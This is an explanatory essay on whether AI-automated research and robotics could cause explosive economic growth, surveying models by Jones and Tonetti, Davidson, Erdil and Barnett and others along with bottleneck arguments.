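Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose each new generation of chips takes at least a year to make, however fast its designers think. Then only three doublings fit into the four years, and the chips end up eight times as fast.

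Software and chips can also speed each other up. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines such links between fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.7 per cent and chip progress by 0.4 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7 per cent and software progress by 0.4 per cent. Neither field can keep accelerating alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so together they accelerate. The mathematical condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, here 1.1, exceeds 1.

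According to Chan and colleagues, this work shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks those will be, or how much they will slow the rest down.

In another loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund much of their spending. This loop can speed up AI progress before any robot works in a chip factory, but only as far as chip makers and power companies can expand.

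### Factories that build factories

More and better chips would not change most of the physical world. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three steps by which AI might transform it. First, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that, with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could build a complete copy of themselves in about a year. Eventually, machines built on a molecular scale might copy themselves within days or weeks.

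Directing human workers is the most plausible step, because it needs no new machines. An AI could guide a newly hired laboratory technician through an unfamiliar procedure, or plan a building site so that nobody waits for a delivery. However, a tenfold rise in output seems too high for most industries, because even perfectly directed workers would need about ten times as many materials, and usually more equipment.

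If the number of robot factories doubled every year, one factory would become about a thousand in ten years. Suppose a robot factory costs $1 billion, and each year it makes $1 billion worth of equipment and loses a tenth of its value to wear. If all the equipment goes into new factories, their total value grows by 90 per cent a year and doubles in 13 months. If half goes to customers, the total grows by 40 per cent a year and takes about two years to double. Both figures assume the factory makes everything a new factory needs. If it has to buy chips, transformers or copper from suppliers who can expand by only 10 per cent a year, the doubling time will eventually rise to about seven years.

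The world's stock of robots now grows far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Growth is slow partly because companies buy robots only for tasks that robots do well, so a cleverer AI could raise demand by making robots useful for more tasks.

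Robots are still much less dexterous than people. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, said in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 11 months. The work was useful, but it was mostly one task. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, failed more often than any other part of the robot. Better software would not by itself make such parts last longer. A researcher whom Forethought interviewed also said that a lack of real-world data severely limits robotics, although simulation can supply some of the missing data.

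Construction is slow even for companies with plenty of money. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Some projects go much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. But it used an existing factory building and chips from factories that other companies had spent years building. AI could probably shorten many projects by planning them better, and robots could work through the night, but the first new factories would still depend on today's suppliers.

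Energy would soon become a problem at a one-year doubling time. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. If their use doubled every year, it would exceed today's world supply in just over six years. The agency also found that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in rich countries. Companies can avoid some of this delay by generating electricity on site, but manufacturers would then have to make the turbines or solar panels.

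Materials may take even longer. S&P Global, a financial data company, found in 2023 that recent mines had taken almost 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Exploration, studies and permits took up most of that time, so better analysis and quicker decisions could shorten it considerably. Recycling and substitute materials would also help. But even five years would be too long to wait for copper in a robot economy that doubled every year.

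People can also refuse to let companies build. Local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. Robot factories, mines and power stations would need permission too, and local people might have even less reason to welcome sites that employed almost nobody. A government that feared a rival could override such objections, as governments have done in wartime, so the delay would probably vary widely between countries.

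### Why faster AI research may not speed up everything else

An intelligence explosion in software would not guarantee explosive industrial growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow abilities. An AI can test a change to an algorithm on a computer and see whether it works, so it can practise millions of times. It can't practise running a hospital or repairing a turbine in the same way. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research, mathematics and programming while improving slowly at work where feedback is slower or less clear.

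An AI that was superhuman at research might find a way to learn from far fewer examples. It could then become good at physical work after watching a few people do it, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress. This is possible, but we can't infer from r whether it will happen, because r measures only how much research effort improves software. Even if AI mastered every kind of physical work, it would still need machines, materials and permission to build.

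AI research could also speed up long before new factories were finished. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, it becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. A chip factory begun on the same day would be less than half finished by then if it took as long to build as TSMC's in Arizona. The AI could redesign later factories, but it would have to start with the laboratories, power stations and machines that people had already built.

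A self-improving AI might first use its abilities to improve those laboratories. Another suggestion from Forethought's interviews was that companies with abundant AI labour should develop physical laboratories that give results quickly, perhaps very different from today's. Capable's 24-hour drug tests are an early example, although such laboratories would not remove the delays caused by steps that must happen one after another.

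## How much growth do the competing estimates predict, and why do they differ?

Faster research speeds up economic growth when its results let people produce more with the same labour and equipment, which economists measure as higher total factor productivity. If AI doubled the speed of research in every field, productivity would at first grow about twice as fast. Productivity growth is unlikely to double, though, because some fields have far more thinking for AI to speed up than others, and people need the products of all of them.

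### Why bottlenecks apply twice

Benjamin Jones's model of research calculates the gain within a single field. He describes a "double bottleneck", in which the slowest tasks hold back research in each field and the slowest fields hold back the economy.

By his formula, machines that are a hundred times as productive make research about twice as fast. Suppose this happens in the fields that serve half of the economy, such as software, electronics and chemicals, so that productivity there grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 2. In the other half, which includes childcare, housing and restaurants, it still grows by 2 per cent, so the whole economy grows by 3 per cent at first. But as electronics and chemicals get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and progress in those fields adds less to overall growth. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is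 one half, growth falls to about 2.5 per cent after fifty years and then gradually falls towards 2. Output after fifty years is 45 per cent higher than it would have been without the faster research, and it can never be more than twice as high.

Economists call this drift Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Jones sees the same pattern in health. A patient cured of heart disease may still die of cancer or live for years with dementia, so a large rise in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once.

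Computers are good evidence for the second bottleneck. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist, points out that he now carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as in the early 1970s. Yet information technology has accounted for only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of the value of American output since the mid-1980s, because prices fell so quickly.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay on AI, discusses an even longer record, in which American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electric power, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. The economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent, in which case AI may also do no more than maintain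 that rate. However, each of them left a great deal of work to people, so the record is a poor guide to a technology that could do nearly all of it.

### What if software were infinitely productive?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much American output would rise if machines became infinitely good at everything that software now does. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and with an elasticity of one half, output would rise by about 2 per cent.

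To see why, let S be the output of software tasks and R the output of all other tasks. With an elasticity of one half, total output Y is given by

1/Y = a/S + b/R

where a and b are fixed numbers that reflect how much each kind of task matters. In a competitive market, the price of software equals the amount that one more unit of it adds to total output. It follows that software's share of the economy equals the share of a/S in the sum on the right, which is 2 per cent. If software becomes infinitely productive, a/S falls to zero. The sum is then 98 per cent of what it was, so output is 1/0.98, or about 1.02 times, what it was.

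For other cases, if s is the share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti also apply this to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume it accounts for half of all wages, or a third of the economy.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
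|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Their preferred elasticity is 0.3. At that value, a machine that did all the country's office work instantly and for free would raise output by 19 per cent. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay gives the same gain for machines that replace half of all inputs instead of a third, which by the formula implies an elasticity of 0.2. The two calculations agree only because the essay assumes both more automation and stronger bottlenecks, which offset each other.

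The 19 per cent estimate holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the displaced office workers stayed at home. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, twice as many people would be doing the physical work, and the same model gives a gain of 48 per cent. Many office workers would be worse at these jobs, so the true figure would probably lie between 19 and 48 per cent.

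Software's 2 per cent share also covers only what people pay for the things software does now. A program that could run a robot well enough to rewire a house would be doing an electrician's task, which falls outside the 2 per cent. So the calculation is a good reason to doubt that perfect software of today's kind would make us rich, but it cannot show how many other tasks AI will take over.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

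To study that question, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which firms gradually hand tasks over to machines, switching each task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. Because the two cost the same at that point, the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines' productivity at a given task has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Over twenty years, that difference would double machines' productivity relative to workers'.

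By their estimate, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept getting better at the old ones, the economy would have missed out on at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. This is a strong reason to care more about the range of tasks AI can do than about how well it does a few of them.

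Jones and Tonetti's estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT, however. They asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of them machines did in each period, a step they call "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, their estimate of the machines' lead would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

For the future, the model also includes research. New ideas improve machines, which lets firms automate more tasks, including research tasks. That raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. The simulations run this loop under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

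If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Until about the end of the century, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3 per cent of them. Jones and Tonetti write that incomes in 2060 would be 13 per cent above their old trend, but the growth rates they report suggest a gap of about half that size in 2060, reaching 13 per cent around 2075.

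If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, their lead is 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth then starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income becomes infinite before 2060, which in practice means that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies. American income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since 2019, so the economy is not on this path so far. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

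For growth to explode eventually, a number they call Φ (phi) has to exceed 1, like r in the models of AI research. If spending on research rises by 1 per cent, income per person eventually rises by Φ per cent, and some of that income goes back into research. They calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the first case and 2.06 for the second. A value of 0.95 is so close to 1 that growth would approach 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long time.

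Φ also gives an estimate of the effect of faster research alone. Benjamin Jones's limit for infinitely able machines that take over no human tasks was a 2.25-fold speedup of research. In this model, speeding up all research that much has the same effect as spending 2.25 times as much on it. With Φ at 0.95, income per person would end up 2.25^0.95, or about 2.2, times as high as it would otherwise have been, not counting the effect of any further research the extra income paid for. The gain would take decades to arrive. If it took fifty years, growth would be about 1.5 percentage points a year higher over that period. That is far from explosive, but it would be the largest lasting acceleration in American history.

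Jones and Tonetti warn on the first page that their numbers may change, and they have. The figures above come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, whose abstract puts the machines' lead at 3 points or more. The February abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put it at 5 points or more. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk, reports that income would become infinite in about two centuries if machines came to do every task.

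Version 0.5 followed in May. Slides that Charles Jones showed on 1 May put growth in the slow case at 2.6 per cent, up from 2.5 in the March version. In the fast case, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6 to 13 per cent, and incomes around 2050 rose from about 7 times the old trend to more than 23 times. The fast forecast is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions.

### Does the model leave out what is new about AI?

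In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the model is a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. He points out that a growth economist would have recognised all of its parts ten years ago. He was writing about an earlier version, which predicted output only 4 per cent higher by 2040.

One of his objections is that every new idea in the model improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong incentives to direct their research at the tasks that limit their output. If care workers became the scarcest workers, for example, a company that built a good care robot would make a lot of money. This is a fair point, but companies had the same incentives in the past, and the historical data already include the results.

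Coey also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves other technologies, such as tractors. He suggests tracking AI research separately and adding a third input, digital workers, whose number companies can increase by investing. Those changes would make the model much better suited to studying an intelligence explosion. They would not by themselves remove the bottlenecks, because digital workers cannot do manual tasks until somebody builds robots to carry them out.

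His most important objection is that Jones and Tonetti assume ideas will keep getting harder to find at the rate estimated in earlier studies. If AI is better than people at combining old results, that rate might fall. The model represents this with a parameter written as lower-case φ. Suppose AI raised φ from −2 to −1. Φ would then rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, so even the slow case would end in an explosion. But by Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, the explosion would take about 1/(0.42 × 0.02), or roughly 120 years, from a starting growth rate of 2 per cent. The change would therefore matter much less over the next few decades than in the long run.

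In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak, accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because he thinks robots will match typical human workers at general physical labour by around 2030. He argues that once people are no longer the weak links, how strongly human work holds back the rest hardly matters. He also points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

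Bayesian Investor is right that his forecast and the model are compatible. The disagreement is almost entirely about robots, and his evidence about them is thin. He relies mainly on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the trend carries over to physical work. But factories have to build robots, and the world's stock of them is still growing slowly. He also expects energy to limit growth after 2030. If so, the elasticity would still matter, because it would determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else.

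### Broad automation instead of faster research

*Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D*, published in March 2025 by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, starts its argument from official American figures on labour productivity, the output of an hour's work. They calculate that spending on research and development has accounted for only about 20 per cent of productivity growth since 1988. About half came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment, and the remaining 30 per cent or so from other sources, such as better management and learning on the job.

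They also argue that an AI able to take over research completely would have to be able to do most other jobs, because scientists handle equipment, manage people and organise projects as well as think. Research takes up about 3 per cent of the economy, according to Benjamin Jones, while wages of all kinds take up about two-thirds. A company with such an AI would therefore have a much larger market in ordinary work than in research.

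The historical figures probably understate the importance of research. In the standard theory of growth, which Robert Solow published in 1956, firms keep adding equipment mainly because technology keeps improving. If nobody had invented anything since 1988, offices would have bought more typewriters and fax machines for a while and then stopped, because a secretary has little use for a second typewriter. Some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to equipment therefore depended on research. Charles Jones allowed for this in a 2022 review of growth theory, and credited roughly half of American growth to research.

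Erdil and Barnett's argument about the future does not need the lower figure. Adding equipment brings smaller and smaller gains today because the number of workers stays about the same. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, an economy can double both, and output doubles even if nobody discovers anything. Output then grows each year by

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

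Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, that a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. With those figures, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent. To reach 30 per cent, either a dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year without human help, or the economy would have to invest half of its output and a dollar of machines would have to produce 70 cents. Machines that productive do not exist, and designing them would take a lot of research, so research matters in this account too, but mostly as a way to get machines that can do the other work in the economy.

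In a 2023 review, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, though they did not think anyone should be highly confident of it. Someone can accept this and still believe that faster research would add little by itself. The argument that faster theory would change little is about an AI that leaves most other work to people, so it gives no reason to expect slow growth from an AI that does that work too.

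### Where the estimates part ways

Two estimates from 2024 are useful for comparison, although they concern AI far weaker than today's. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise productivity by a total of about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect in that time, about 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving, about 14 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method but questioned some of his choices, and arrived at about 0.7 per cent a year, roughly ten times as much.

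| Estimate | What AI is assumed to do | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Cuts costs in about 5% of work | Adds less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth for ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Cuts costs in more of the work | Adds about 0.7 points a year for ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, infinite software | Does everything software does now, perfectly | Raises output once, by 1–2% |
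| Jones and Tonetti, cognitive work | Does all work that needs only a computer, perfectly | Raises output once, by about 19% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Continues past automation | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Makes all machines improve like computers | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040, explosion before 2060 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | Replaces human labour broadly | Growth about ten times as fast is plausible |
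| Bayesian Investor | Matches people at physical work by about 2030 | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

None of these estimates isolates theoretical discovery. The 2024 figures leave out faster research, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations combine it with everything else that machines do. The estimates differ so widely mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the work left for people.

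The first assumption concerns whether people will always do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Suppose people always keep 5 per cent of tasks and machines become infinitely good at the rest. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its starting level, or somewhat more if displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. After that, output can grow only as fast as people get better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. Bayesian Investor replies that patients with dementia may still need people, but that a company can expand its factories without providing that care.

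Over the next thirty years, how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks matters more. In the slow case, the share falls by about 1.7 per cent a year at first and takes about 40 years to halve. In the fast case, it falls by 4 per cent a year and halves in about 17 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did roughly a fifth of tasks in 2023. Bayesian Investor's forecast roughly requires robots and AI to cut that to 1 per cent by 2030, so the share would have to halve about once a year from now on, around 40 times as fast as in the slow case. This assumption is the easiest to check, because anyone can count each year which jobs machines have taken over.

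The elasticity affects the estimate most when machines do many tasks but not all. In the same case, where machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks, an elasticity of one half would let output rise 20-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Benjamin Jones uses a value equivalent to one half for tasks within research. Jones and Tonetti assume considerably stronger bottlenecks, using 0.3 for tasks in the economy. Both values come from past changes, so they may overstate the bottlenecks once people have had decades to adapt to AI.

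Finally, the highest estimates require machines that can build more machines with little human help, as in Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion. Without such machines, the pace of human construction work and mining limits growth, however quickly AI designs new products.

Charles Jones thinks growth will speed up substantially only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In his slides, he still predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and says that a change can be very large even if it takes 30 years instead of five.

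### What a small acceleration is worth

Even a modest acceleration in growth makes a large difference over a long period. Benjamin Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year, which he takes as the average since the Industrial Revolution, with growth of 2.6 per cent. After 150 years, living standards would be about 15 times their starting level at the slower rate (1.018^150) and about 47 times at the faster rate (1.026^150), so people would be more than three times as rich as they would have been without the acceleration.

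A rise from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent is a 1.44-fold speed-up, which is also Jones's limit for an infinitely able AI that does only half of the tasks machines do in research today and none of the tasks people do. So even with strong bottlenecks inside each field, faster thinking could be enough for a rise of this size. The second bottleneck makes such a rise harder to achieve, because the speed-up would have to reach most of the economy, not just the fields that AI suits best.

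The faster growth would also have to last, although progress tends to get harder. An extra 0.8 points a year would leave people permanently about 8 per cent richer than otherwise if it lasted ten years, and about 27 per cent richer if it lasted thirty. To keep growth at 2.6 per cent for 150 years, AI would have to keep improving or taking over new tasks for most of that time.
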